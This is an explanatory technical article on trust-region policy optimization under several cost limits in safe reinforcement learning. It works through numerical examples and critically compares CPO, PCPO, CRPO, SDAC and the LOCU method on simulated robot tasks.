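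The one-limit formulas give a multiplier of 0.798 for limit 1 alone and 1.015 for limit 2 alone. If we apply both penalties together, a full trust-region step is (−0.052, 0.024, 0.129), with a predicted gain of 0.101. The best allowed step gains 0.199, nearly twice as much. Each penalty also lowers the other cost, so together they reduce the first cost by 0.052, even though limit 1 allows it to rise by 0.02.

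### Why the closed form stops at one limit

As before, eliminating λ from the dual problem leaves a convex problem with one unknown per limit:

minimize √(2δ(g − Bν)ᵀH⁻¹(g − Bν)) − cᵀν over ν ≥ 0

The equivalent problem, maximizing cᵀν minus the square root, has a concave objective. If we knew which multipliers were positive, we could set the derivatives with respect to them to zero and solve. But any subset of the limits might be active, and m limits have 2ᵐ subsets, so 18 limits have 262,144. With one limit there are only two subsets, and Theorem 2 of the CPO paper gives a candidate for each.

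The limits that the TRPO step breaks are not always the ones active at the solution. In the example, the TRPO step is (0.082, 0.082, 0.082) and breaks both limits. If limit 1 had a slack of 0.06, the step would still break both, but only limit 2 would be active at the solution. A limit that the TRPO step satisfies can also be active. With b₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and the original slacks, the TRPO step raises the second cost by 0.016, which is within its slack of 0.05. But enforcing limit 1 alone would change the step's direction and raise the second cost by 0.067, so both limits are active at the solution.

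A general-purpose solver can search for the answer numerically. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* forms the dual with both λ and ν and passes it to a convex optimization solver. The alternative is to guess which constraints are active, solve the resulting problem exactly, and correct the guess if it is wrong.

### The solution for a known active set

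Once we know the active limits, the sliding procedure for one limit carries over. Let B, c, r and S contain only the entries for the active limits. The step must lie on all their boundaries at once, and the nearest such point to the current policy is

x₀ = −H⁻¹BS⁻¹c

From there, the step moves in the direction that raises reward fastest without changing any active cost:

d = H⁻¹(g − BS⁻¹r)

It stops at the edge of the trust region. The movements to x₀ and along d are perpendicular in the geometry of H, so Pythagoras's theorem again gives the distance:

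λ = √((q − rᵀS⁻¹r)/(2δ − cᵀS⁻¹c))

x = x₀ + d/λ

The multipliers are ν = S⁻¹(λc + r). With one active limit, S⁻¹ is 1/s and these are the earlier formulas.

Because the problem is convex, the result solves the full problem if it passes two tests. The step must not break any limit outside the active set, and no multiplier may be negative. A negative multiplier means that moving off that limit's boundary, to the allowed side, would raise the predicted reward. Once a candidate passes both tests, there is no need to check the other subsets.

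### Searching for the active set

An active-set method usually finds the right subset after trying only a few. Lim and Yoo use this version:

1. Compute the TRPO step. If it meets every limit, accept it.
2. Otherwise, make the limit that it breaks by the largest amount active.
3. Compute the step and multipliers for the current active set.
4. If any multiplier is negative, remove the limit with the most negative one and return to line 3.
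5. If the step breaks another limit, add the one that it breaks by the largest amount and return to line 3.
6. Otherwise, accept the step.

In the example, the TRPO step exceeds limit 1 by 0.062 and limit 2 by 0.064, so the search starts with limit 2:

| Active limits | λ | ν₁ | ν₂ | Step | Predicted gain | Limit still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25 | 0 | 0 | (0.082, 0.082, 0.082) | 0.245 | 1 and 2 |
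| 2 | 7.709 | 0 | 1.015 | (0.051, 0.024, 0.130) | 0.205 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 7.593 | 0.369 | 0.799 | (0.02, 0.0475, 0.132) | 0.199 | None |

With both limits active, the first coordinate must be 0.02. Limit 2 then requires 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.8 × x₂ = 0.05, so the second coordinate is 0.0475. The third coordinate uses what remains of the trust region. Adding limit 1 lowers ν₂ from 1.015 to 0.799, because the penalty on the first cost also reduces the second.

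This run never removes a limit, but line 4 becomes necessary if limit 2 instead has b₂ = (8, 6, 0) and a slack of 0.8. The TRPO step exceeds this new limit by 0.343, so the search starts with limit 2 and then adds limit 1. With both active, the step is (0.02, 0.107, 0.091) and ν₂ is −0.029, so the search removes limit 2. The resulting step, (0.02, 0.099, 0.099), meets both limits and has a slightly higher gain.

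The search started with the wrong limit because it measures violations in each cost's own units, and the second cost's violations are large numbers in its units. Nothing in the procedure prevents it from returning to an active set it has already tried, so a program should cap the number of iterations. With only three or four limits, a program could instead try every subset of them.

### Projecting onto the limits in turn

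PCPO avoids the search. Yang and colleagues propose handling several limits by alternating projections, in which the program projects the TRPO step onto each limit in turn. Lim and Yoo show that the result depends on the order unless the cost gradients are perpendicular in the geometry of H. The example confirms this:

| Method | Step | Predicted gain | Share of δ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto limit 1, then limit 2 | (0.004, 0.060, 0.082) | 0.145 | 51% |
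| Project onto limit 2, then limit 1 | (0.02, 0.030, 0.082) | 0.132 | 40% |
| Closest point that meets both limits | (0.02, 0.0475, 0.082) | 0.149 | 47% |
| Dual solution | (0.02, 0.0475, 0.132) | 0.199 | 100% |

Since b₁ and b₂ overlap, the second projection also lowers the first cost, which was already at its limit, so the projections correct more than necessary. But the order of the projections explains only a small part of the lost gain. Even an exact projection onto both limits at once gains just 0.149, because PCPO does not use the rest of the trust region to move along the boundary.

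Lim and Yoo also show that, when the policy meets its limits, every projection that changes the step shortens it. If many limits conflict with the reward gradient, repeated projections can remove most of the gain.

When two cost gradients point in partly opposite directions, projecting onto each limit once may not satisfy both. With b₂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the TRPO step breaks only limit 1. Projecting onto limit 1 breaks limit 2, and projecting onto limit 2 then breaks limit 1 again by 0.002. Each further round reduces the remaining violation to 36 percent of its previous size, so the program needs a stopping rule.

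### Nearly parallel gradients

The active-set formulas use S⁻¹, which becomes unreliable when cost gradients are nearly parallel. The relevant cosine between two of them is

ρ = b₁ᵀH⁻¹b₂/√(s₁₁s₂₂)

where s₁₁ and s₂₂ are diagonal entries of S. If both gradients have unit length, the eigenvalues of S are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Their ratio, the condition number, shows how strongly errors can grow when a program solves a system with S. It is 4 for ρ = 0.6 and 199 for ρ = 0.99.

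The multipliers can be unstable even when the step is stable. Suppose b₂ = (0.99, 0.141, 0), which makes ρ = 0.99, and limit 1 still has a slack of 0.02. If limit 2 has a slack of 0.0338, only limit 1 is active and its multiplier is 0.80. If limit 2's slack falls to 0.0328, only limit 2 is active and its multiplier is 0.82. This 3 percent change in one slack moves the whole penalty from limit 1 to limit 2, but changes no coordinate of the step by more than about 0.006.

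Numerical errors can do more harm. At ρ = 0.99, an error of just over 1 percent in the off-diagonal entry of S can make one eigenvalue negative, and the formulas are then no longer valid. Ten CG iterations can easily leave an error of that size. Lim and Yoo's inner-product formulas from the one-limit case prevent negative eigenvalues, but an eigenvalue can still be very close to zero.

Differences in scale cause a similar problem even for perpendicular gradients. If one cost gradient is a thousand times longer than another, their diagonal entries in S differ by a factor of a million. Adding a small constant to the diagonal, a common remedy for near-singular matrices, then affects the limits unequally. With entries of 1 and 0.000001, adding 0.0001 hardly changes the first multiplier but makes the second about a hundred times too small, so the program barely enforces that limit. Dividing each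 cost gradient and its gap by √sᵢᵢ first would put all limits on the same scale without changing the problem.

Yao and colleagues address redundant and conflicting limits in algorithms with learned multipliers. They call two limits redundant if the cosine between their gradients is above a chosen threshold, and conflicting if it is below a negative threshold. Redundant limits make such algorithms too cautious, while conflicting ones can trap the policy in a poor local optimum. Their method, gradient shaping, goes through the limits in random order and skips any that is redundant with or conflicts with one already selected. It then picks one of the selected limits at random and applies only that limit's penalty, multiplied by the fraction of limits selected.

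An individual update can therefore ignore a limit that the policy is breaking. Lim and Yoo also object that gradient shaping measures ordinary angles between gradients instead of angles in the geometry of H. For example, if H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the gradients b₁ = (10, 1) and b₂ = (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but they are orthogonal in the geometry of H because b₁ᵀH⁻¹b₂ = 1 − 1 = 0. Gradient shaping could skip one of these limits as redundant, although their costs respond to independent changes in behavior.

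Gradient shaping still needs well-chosen settings for the multipliers. Lim and Yoo tested 30 combinations five times each on a Circle task with three limits. Only a narrow range kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

### LOCU: turning the ellipsoid into a ball

Lim and Yoo's method, Löwdin-Orthogonalized Constraint Updates (LOCU, October 2026), solves the joint problem with m limits in at most m + 1 new coordinates, because some optimal step is always a combination of the natural gradients.

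Put the natural gradients H⁻¹g, H⁻¹b₁, …, H⁻¹bₘ into the columns of a matrix N, and let K = NᵀHN. The entries of K are the familiar numbers q, r and S. LOCU then computes

U = NK^(−1/2)

where K^(−1/2) is the inverse of the matrix square root of K. This gives UᵀHU = I, so the columns of U are perpendicular and have unit length in the geometry of H. For any step x = Uw, the predicted divergence is ½wᵀw. The ellipsoid has become a ball of radius √(2δ), and each cost limit is still a linear constraint on w. LOCU runs the active-set search in these coordinates and converts the answer back with x = Uw.

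The physicist Per-Olov Löwdin introduced this construction in 1950 for calculations with atomic wave functions. The more common Gram–Schmidt method processes the directions in order. For b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which are 53 degrees apart, Gram–Schmidt keeps b₁ fixed and turns b₂ by 37 degrees. Löwdin's method turns each by 18.4 degrees, regardless of their order.

In exact arithmetic, any perpendicular basis for the same directions gives the same step. The change of basis simplifies the formulas but does not improve the conditioning of S, because the inner products of the cost gradients in the new coordinates are still the entries of S. LOCU therefore needs other measures against near-parallel gradients. It raises very small eigenvalues of K to a minimum value before inverting K, and it reduces the problem beforehand in two ways.

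**Screening.** LOCU discards limit i if its slack is at least √(2δsᵢᵢ), the most that any step in the trust region can raise that cost. In the example this is 0.141 for both limits, so LOCU keeps both. This test never changes the solution. LOCU also discards a limit if its gradient length √sᵢᵢ is below a threshold, 0.01 by default. This second test is less safe because gradient length depends on the units of cost, so a limit can be discarded merely because its cost has a small scale. In a walking-robot experiment with 18 limits, an average of about five remained after screening by the end of training.

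LOCU links two cost gradients if |ρ| is at least 1 − ε and puts linked gradients in the same group. In each group, only the gradient of the limit with the least slack relative to its gradient's length contributes a direction to U. Because the test uses the absolute value, it also groups nearly opposite gradients, such as those of an upper and a lower limit on speed.

LOCU still enforces every limit in a group, and it computes each linearized cost exactly for any step x = Uw. Grouping can therefore lower the reward, but LOCU still detects any violation that the linearization predicts. Lim and Yoo call the local effect of grouping negligible, citing a bound on how differently two grouped costs can respond to a step. But at ε = 0.05, the bound is 32 percent of the largest possible response, which is not negligible. The bound also covers only directly linked pairs. Gradients at 0, 18 and 36 degrees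 would all join one group at this ε, although the first and last have a cosine of only 0.81.

Grouping also misses some near-singular cases. The gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707, 0.01) are at least 45 degrees apart, but they lie almost in one plane, so S is nearly singular. Lim and Yoo acknowledge this and rely on the adjustment to K to handle it.

### Circle with up to nine limits

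Lim and Yoo tested LOCU on Circle with a ball, a car and a drone, using costs that Yao and colleagues had defined. A time step incurs a cost of 1 if the robot is outside the strip, and separate costs apply if it moves too fast or too slowly. The version with two limits has no minimum speed. Each result averages five training runs, with 100 test episodes for each of the last five saved policies. All the trust-region methods in these tests used a KL limit of 0.001.

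With two cost limits, LOCU met both for all three robots. For the ball and the drone, it had the highest return of the methods that met the limits, and for the car its return was competitive.

The harder tests used only the ball. In one series, Lim and Yoo raised the minimum speed from 0 to 0.8 of a reference maximum. In the other, they added similar limits of each type:

| Version | Number of limits | Strip half-width | Maximum speed | Minimum speed |
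|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Two of each | 6 | 6, 6.5 | 1.0, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.65 |
| Three of each | 9 | 6, 6.5, 7 | 1.0, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 |

LOCU met all its limits, and its return fell by about 21 percent in each series. The other methods often broke limits, and their returns fell by 26 to 49 percent as the minimum speed rose and by 13 to 32 percent as the number of limits grew. At least one of them therefore lost less return than LOCU when limits were added, but a policy that breaks a limit can more easily keep its return.

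The second series doesn't isolate the effect of redundant limits. The extra strip limits are redundant, since a robot within 6 units of the center is also within 7, but the extra speed limits narrow the preferred range from 0.6–1.0 to 0.7–0.9. Because the reward depends on speed, some loss of return was unavoidable. The paper also labels 0.6 and 1.0 as the tightest speed limits, although 0.7 and 0.9 are stricter, so it is unclear whether the results labeled "tightest" show the strictest limits. A ball that has not yet learned to move also violates the minimum speed limit, so the results depend partly on LOCU's recovery step.

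A version of LOCU without Löwdin's construction learned more slowly than CPO with a general-purpose solver and reached a good return only late in training. When the researchers also removed screening and grouping, some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's return. The first version scaled each natural gradient to unit length but kept a solver that assumes perpendicular directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, a step with equal parts of both has 60 percent more divergence than the solver calculates. The test therefore shows that the solver needs a perpendicular basis, but it doesn't show that the basis must come from Löwdin's construction.

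A more informative comparison, with Gram–Schmidt, used the nine-limit task with noise added to the robot's observations. Gram–Schmidt generally did better than Löwdin's method when it processed the gradients in their original order, but worse in random or reverse order. The main advantage of Löwdin's method is therefore that it doesn't require finding a good order for the gradients.

Setting the grouping threshold ε to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 gave very similar final returns on the nine-limit task, and the costs ended below their limits. Combining a much smaller gradient threshold and much less damping of H with a looser CG tolerance raised the return slightly but made the runs vary more.

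### The cost of each further limit

Each additional limit requires its own CG solve for H⁻¹bᵢ. With 10 iterations per solve, one limit requires 20 products with H, three require 40 and nine require 100. The remaining work is small by comparison. For nine limits, K has 55 distinct entries, each computed as one inner product of two vectors as long as the parameter vector. The active-set search then uses matrices with at most 10 rows.

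Lim and Yoo measured complete training runs on a desktop computer with one graphics card. They also rewrote Circle for a point robot so that the hardware could simulate the robot and process the limits in parallel. The table compares LOCU with three other methods. SDAC is the algorithm from *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, CRPO corrects one broken limit at a time, and the last column is TRPO with learned multipliers. Times are in minutes and seconds:

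| Code | Limits | LOCU | SDAC | CRPO | TRPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 17:08 | 18:20 | 17:23 | 16:27 |
| Standard | 9 | 25:02 | 25:40 | 22:53 | 17:05 |
| Parallel | 6 | 10:19 | 10:55 | 10:18 | 10:22 |
| Parallel | 15 | 10:44 | 11:19 | 10:22 | 10:29 |

In the standard code, going from two limits to nine added almost eight minutes to LOCU's run. CRPO needs only one natural gradient per update, yet its time rose by five and a half minutes, so the extra CG solves probably explain only part of LOCU's increase. Each limit also needs its own network to predict future cost, which takes time to train. In the parallel code, nine further limits added only 25 seconds, or about 4 percent.

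H does not depend on the costs, so a program may be able to save computation by approximating the inverse of H once per update, for example with the Kronecker-factored method of Martens and Grosse, and applying it to every gradient. Lim and Yoo suggest this but have not tested whether the approximation is accurate enough for several limits.

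## Starting from a policy that breaks several limits

An untrained policy can break several limits at once. For example, a two-legged robot that has not learned to walk falls over, breaking its limits on both body tilt and height. CPO's recovery step handles only one limit because it moves along −H⁻¹b, the direction that lowers one cost fastest, without accounting for the others.

Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.01, and let the cost gradients be b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), which are 127 degrees apart. The recovery step for limit 1 is (−0.141, 0), which lowers cost 1 by 0.141 but raises cost 2 by 0.085. The recovery step for limit 2 likewise raises cost 1 by 0.085.

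The trust region may also contain steps that meet each limit separately but no step that meets both. Suppose both gaps are 0.1. A step in the trust region can lower either cost by up to 0.141, which is enough to close either gap on its own. But the shortest step that closes both is (−0.1, −0.2), and its predicted divergence is 0.025, two and a half times δ.

A simple extension of CPO's rule lowers the sum of all the costs that exceed their limits, using the sum of their gradients. Lim and Yoo use it in the version of CPO that they compare with LOCU. In the example, the gradients sum to (0.4, 0.8), and the step (−0.063, −0.126) lowers both costs by 0.063. However, the step depends on the units used for each cost. If we measure cost 2 in units ten times smaller, its gradient becomes (−6, 8), the sum becomes (−5, 8), and the step raises cost 1 by 0.075.

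### CRPO: one broken limit at a time

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO) avoids combining gradients. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, give this procedure:

1. Estimate every expected cost under the current policy.
2. If each cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance η, add the policy to a list of candidates and take one step that raises reward.
3. Otherwise, choose any cost that exceeds its limit by more than η and take one step that lowers it.
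4. After T updates, return a random policy from the list.

Any policy optimization method, including TRPO, can supply the steps. The rule for choosing among broken limits is open. Lim and Yoo choose one at random, with probability proportional to the size of each violation.

With full TRPO steps, η = 0 and fixed gradients, CRPO needs four updates in the example:

| Update | Cost lowered | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
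|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.041 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.098 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.013 | −0.013 |

Lowering both costs together along (−0.063, −0.126) would take two updates. CRPO is slower because its steps partly cancel. The first two each have length 0.141, but together they move the policy by only 0.126.

Alternating still makes progress, and linear costs show why. With H equal to the identity, let z be a point that meets every limit, and let x be a point where cost i exceeds its limit by e. Moving from x by −αbᵢ changes the squared distance to z by

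−2αbᵢᵀ(x − z) + α²bᵢᵀbᵢ

Since z meets limit i, bᵢᵀ(x − z) is at least e. The distance to z therefore shrinks whenever αbᵢᵀbᵢ is less than 2e. If the step is short enough relative to the remaining violation, lowering one cost that exceeds its limit brings the policy closer to every point that meets all the limits, even if another cost rises. Xu and colleagues prove a similar inequality with KL divergence in place of squared distance.

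Their convergence theorem covers any starting policy. For policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, the bounds on the shortfall in return and the constraint violation are proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so quadrupling T halves both bounds. For a neural network with one hidden layer of width m, the bounds contain another term, roughly proportional to m^(−1/8). Halving that term requires a network about 256 times as wide. The theorem also uses a constant step size, which is smaller for larger T, whereas TRPO's step size changes from update to update.

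Experiments with CRPO have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues tested it with TRPO steps on two small control tasks, cart-pole balancing and a two-link pendulum, with two limits each and ten seeds. CRPO brought the costs within their limits faster than PDO with its best learning rate, and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. Yao and colleagues tested the TRPO-based version of CRPO on the ball's Circle task with two limits. It had the highest return, but its normalized cost was 4.51, where 1 means exactly at the limit. Three other ways of handling the limits ended with normalized costs between 1.01 and 1.24.

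### SDAC: a quadratic program over all limits

Safe Distributional Actor-Critic (SDAC), the algorithm from *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, considers every limit in each recovery update. When no step in the trust region meets all the linearized limits, it solves

minimize ½xᵀHx subject to kᵢ + bᵢᵀx ≤ 0 for every limit i

where kᵢ = min(√(2δsᵢᵢ), cᵢ + ζ)

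The researchers call this gradient integration. The program finds the step with the smallest predicted divergence that lowers each cost by at least kᵢ. The positive safety margin ζ sets the target for each cost somewhat below its limit. If kᵢ is negative, cost i is already more than ζ below its limit and may rise by up to −kᵢ.

The minimum in the formula caps the required reduction in cost i at √(2δsᵢᵢ), the most that any step in the trust region can achieve. If cᵢ + ζ is larger than that, the boundary for limit i lies outside the trust region, and SDAC moves it inward until it touches the region's edge. It touches at CPO's recovery step for that limit alone.

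Without truncation, one large violation could dominate the update. For example, let ζ = 0.05 and suppose the gaps are 3 and 0.1. The solution without truncation is the step (−3.05, −2.475). Shortened to fit the trust region, this step lowers cost 1 by 0.110 but cost 2 by only 0.005. With truncation, both thresholds become 0.141 and the solution is (−0.141, −0.283).

The truncated solution can still leave the trust region, since the point that satisfies all the thresholds may be farther away than any one boundary. SDAC therefore clips it:

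step = min(1, √(2δ/(xᵀHx))) × x

Here the factor is 0.447 and the clipped step is (−0.063, −0.126), which lowers both costs by 0.063. Clipping keeps the direction, so every cost that must fall still falls, though by less than kᵢ. Clipping also cannot break a limit that allows its cost to rise, because a shorter step raises that cost by less.

Truncation matters mainly because it removes the influence of distance. With it, SDAC treats a limit just beyond the trust region the same way as one thirty times farther away. The researchers say that truncation makes the update independent of the scale of the gradients, but multiplying a cost by ten multiplies both its gradient and its gap by ten, so apart from ζ, the boundary stays where it was even without truncation.

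### What SDAC's finite-time theorem requires

SDAC's theorem states that gradient integration brings every cost within its limit after finitely many updates if δ is small enough. It makes four assumptions:

- Each cost is a differentiable, convex function of the policy's parameters.
- Its gradient changes at a bounded rate.
- The eigenvalues of H stay above some positive number.
- Some policy meets every limit by more than ζ.

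The proof treats distant and nearby limits separately. For a distant limit, the predicted reduction in cost is proportional to √δ and the error from curvature is proportional to δ, so with a small enough δ the cost falls at every update until the trust region reaches the limit's boundary, including the margin ζ. At that point, cᵢ + ζ is at most √(2δsᵢᵢ). If δ is also small enough to keep √(2δsᵢᵢ) below ζ, then cᵢ is negative and the policy already meets the limit. Because of this last condition, halving ζ can reduce the largest permitted δ to a quarter of its value.

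Neural policies don't generally satisfy the convexity assumption. Even a policy with one parameter can violate it. If the policy takes a costly action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the expected cost p is convex in θ only while p is below one half. Convexity rules out points where the gradient is zero but the policy still breaks a limit. Training a neural network can get stuck at such a point.

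Damping can keep the eigenvalues of the matrix used in the calculation positive, but the fourth assumption fails in the experiments with several limits because the researchers set ζ equal to the smallest limit. A policy would need a negative expected cost to meet that limit by more than ζ, and costs in these tasks are never negative. The theorem therefore does not cover these experiments, whatever the value of δ.

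This choice of ζ also changes the update. For any limit equal to ζ, cᵢ + ζ is the current expected cost, which is positive unless it is zero. SDAC then tries to lower that cost in every recovery update, even when the policy already meets the limit.

The researchers also compared worst-case recovery times but could not prove that gradient integration is faster than correcting one limit at a time. Their argument in its favor assumes that advantage estimates are normally distributed, which they acknowledge is not true.

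### SDAC's results with three limits

The main test used three simulated walking robots: the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago, and the two-legged Cassie. Each robot had to follow changing velocity commands under three limits:

| Cost | Limit, as a share of time steps |
|---|---|
| Body tilted by more than 15 degrees | 2.5% |
| Center of mass below a minimum height (0.7 for Cassie) | 2.5% |
| Feet out of step with a fixed rhythm | 40% |

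A run lasted 500 time steps. If a robot fell, the simulator froze its state until the end of the run, so an early fall kept adding cost.

Averaged over the robots, the next-best algorithm took 1.93 times as many steps as SDAC to satisfy all three limits. SDAC also had the highest return and the fewest violations on every robot. The other algorithms were CPO and another trust-region method, which both corrected one broken limit at a time, and a method with learned multipliers.

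The 1.93 figure measures the whole algorithm, not just its recovery rule, because SDAC also reuses old data, which CPO cannot do, and estimates costs differently. In a separate test that changed only the recovery rule, gradient integration met the limits sooner and with steadier learning curves than a rule that corrected violations in a fixed order. The paper gives no number for the difference. Although SDAC needed fewer simulated steps than CPO, training Mini-Cheetah took 8.4 hours with SDAC and 2.0 hours with CPO.

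### LOCU: the shortest combination of broken limits

LOCU separates the limits that the policy breaks from those it meets. It first looks for weights αᵢ on the gradients of the broken limits:

minimize aᵀH⁻¹a, where a = Σαᵢbᵢ, subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σαᵢ = 1

The vector a is a convex combination of the gradients, and the program finds the shortest one in the geometry of H. LOCU then lowers this combined cost as far as possible without breaking any limit that the policy already meets:

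maximize −aᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ and cᵢ + bᵢᵀx ≤ 0 for every satisfied limit i

The active-set solver for LOCU's ordinary updates also solves this problem. A cost already within its limit may rise, but only up to that limit. The problem always has a solution because the zero step is allowed.

If a is not zero, moving along −H⁻¹a lowers every broken cost to first order. To prove this, take any broken limit i and move a slightly toward its gradient. For t between 0 and 1, a + t(bᵢ − a) is also a convex combination, and its squared length is

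aᵀH⁻¹a + 2t aᵀH⁻¹(bᵢ − a) + t²(bᵢ − a)ᵀH⁻¹(bᵢ − a)

Because a is the shortest combination, this can't be less than aᵀH⁻¹a. For very small t the last term is negligible, so the middle term cannot be negative. Therefore

bᵢᵀH⁻¹a ≥ aᵀH⁻¹a > 0

A step −τH⁻¹a with τ > 0 changes cost i by −τbᵢᵀH⁻¹a, which is negative.

In the example, both weights are one half and a = (0.2, 0.4), which again gives the step (−0.063, −0.126). When only one limit is broken and the others don't interfere, the method reduces to CPO's recovery step.

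The proof covers the direction −H⁻¹a, but a satisfied limit can force LOCU to step in a different direction. For example, if we add a third limit with b₃ = (0, −1) and the policy is exactly at that limit, the second coordinate can no longer decrease. LOCU then takes the step (−0.141, 0), which lowers cost 1 but raises cost 2 by 0.085. No step can lower both broken costs here without breaking limit 3.

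The proof also excludes a = 0. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (−1, 0), any step that lowers one cost raises the other, and equal weights give a = 0. LOCU then leaves the policy unchanged. Lim and Yoo do not guarantee that repeated updates will bring the costs within their limits.

LOCU's step also depends on the units of cost, although every broken cost still falls along −H⁻¹a. The table shows the first update in the two-limit example before and after we measure cost 2 in units ten times smaller. It assumes gaps large enough for SDAC to truncate both thresholds, and it gives all changes in the original units:

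| Rule | Cost 1, same units | Cost 2, same units | Cost 1, new units | Cost 2, new units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | −0.063 | −0.063 | +0.075 | −0.141 |
| SDAC | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| LOCU | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.106 | −0.011 |

LOCU lowers every cost with a positive weight by the same number of units, so the balance between the costs depends on the unit used to measure each one. Dividing each gradient by √sᵢᵢ before choosing the weights would remove this dependence.

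### LOCU and SDAC on walking robots

Lim and Yoo compared the two recovery methods on Cassie and Laikago with the same three types of limit, but the limits applied to a risk-adjusted cost instead of the average cost. They put SDAC's policy update into their own training setup and gave all methods the same kind of cost estimator, so this comparison isolates the effect of the update better than the earlier one. LOCU and SDAC had the best returns and met all the limits. PCRPO, a variant of CRPO with a softer switch between reward and cost steps, did not learn reliably.

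A smaller trust region also affected the two methods similarly on the Circle task with three limits. Both needed more updates to recover, which left fewer for improving reward and lowered their final returns. Their final costs hardly changed.

They differed on a harder task in which Cassie had to walk to a series of goals on a map with eight hazards. This task kept the three walking limits and added limits on forward speed, hazard contact and energy use. At the start, the tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits. SDAC's update failed to recover properly.

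Lim and Yoo attribute the failure to an ill-conditioned quadratic program. The tilt and height gradients were much longer than those for energy and hazard contact, so the diagonal entries of S differed greatly in size. SDAC put large weights on limits with short gradients, where the weights had little effect, and very small weights on the limits that most needed correction.

A small calculation reproduces this pattern. The solution to SDAC's program is x = −H⁻¹Bμ, with one weight μᵢ for each limit. Suppose two cost gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 0.01, and SDAC truncates both thresholds. The weights are then 0.141 and 14.1, and the condition number of S is 10,000. The clipped step moves 0.1 along each gradient, which lowers cost 1 by 0.1 and cost 2 by only 0.001. The step uses half of the permitted divergence on cost 2, and that half is wasted if cost 2's gradient is mostly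 noise.

To test whether the solver was causing the poor recovery, the researchers solved a version of the full problem with Clarabel, a modern convex optimization solver. Recovery improved only partly. Clarabel flagged 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate over five seeds, so frequent solver failures cannot explain the poor results. The results came closest to LOCU's when Clarabel solved the problem in LOCU's coordinates, after LOCU had removed irrelevant and weak-gradient limits, but the policies still broke some limits.

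These tests rule out frequent detected solver failures, but they do not show that conditioning was the only cause. In the calculation above, the uneven weights are the exact solution, not a numerical error. Moving to LOCU's coordinates also removed some limits and changed the recovery objective, so the benefit of the perpendicular basis alone is unknown. SDAC's margin may also have contributed, because it can make the program reduce costs that already meet their limits.

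Removing weak gradients may be especially important for LOCU, because the shortest combination gives them the most weight. Suppose two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.02, both above LOCU's default threshold of 0.01. LOCU's recovery step then lowers each cost by only 0.003, while SDAC's step lowers the first cost by 0.1. So LOCU can recover more slowly than SDAC when a broken limit has a weak gradient that passes the threshold.

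Lim and Yoo also tested LOCU on the navigation task with two looser copies of each limit added, such as tilt limits of 20 and 25 degrees alongside the original 15. This raised the number of limits from 6 to 18 without changing which policies were allowed. LOCU maintained its return and met all 18 limits by the end of training.
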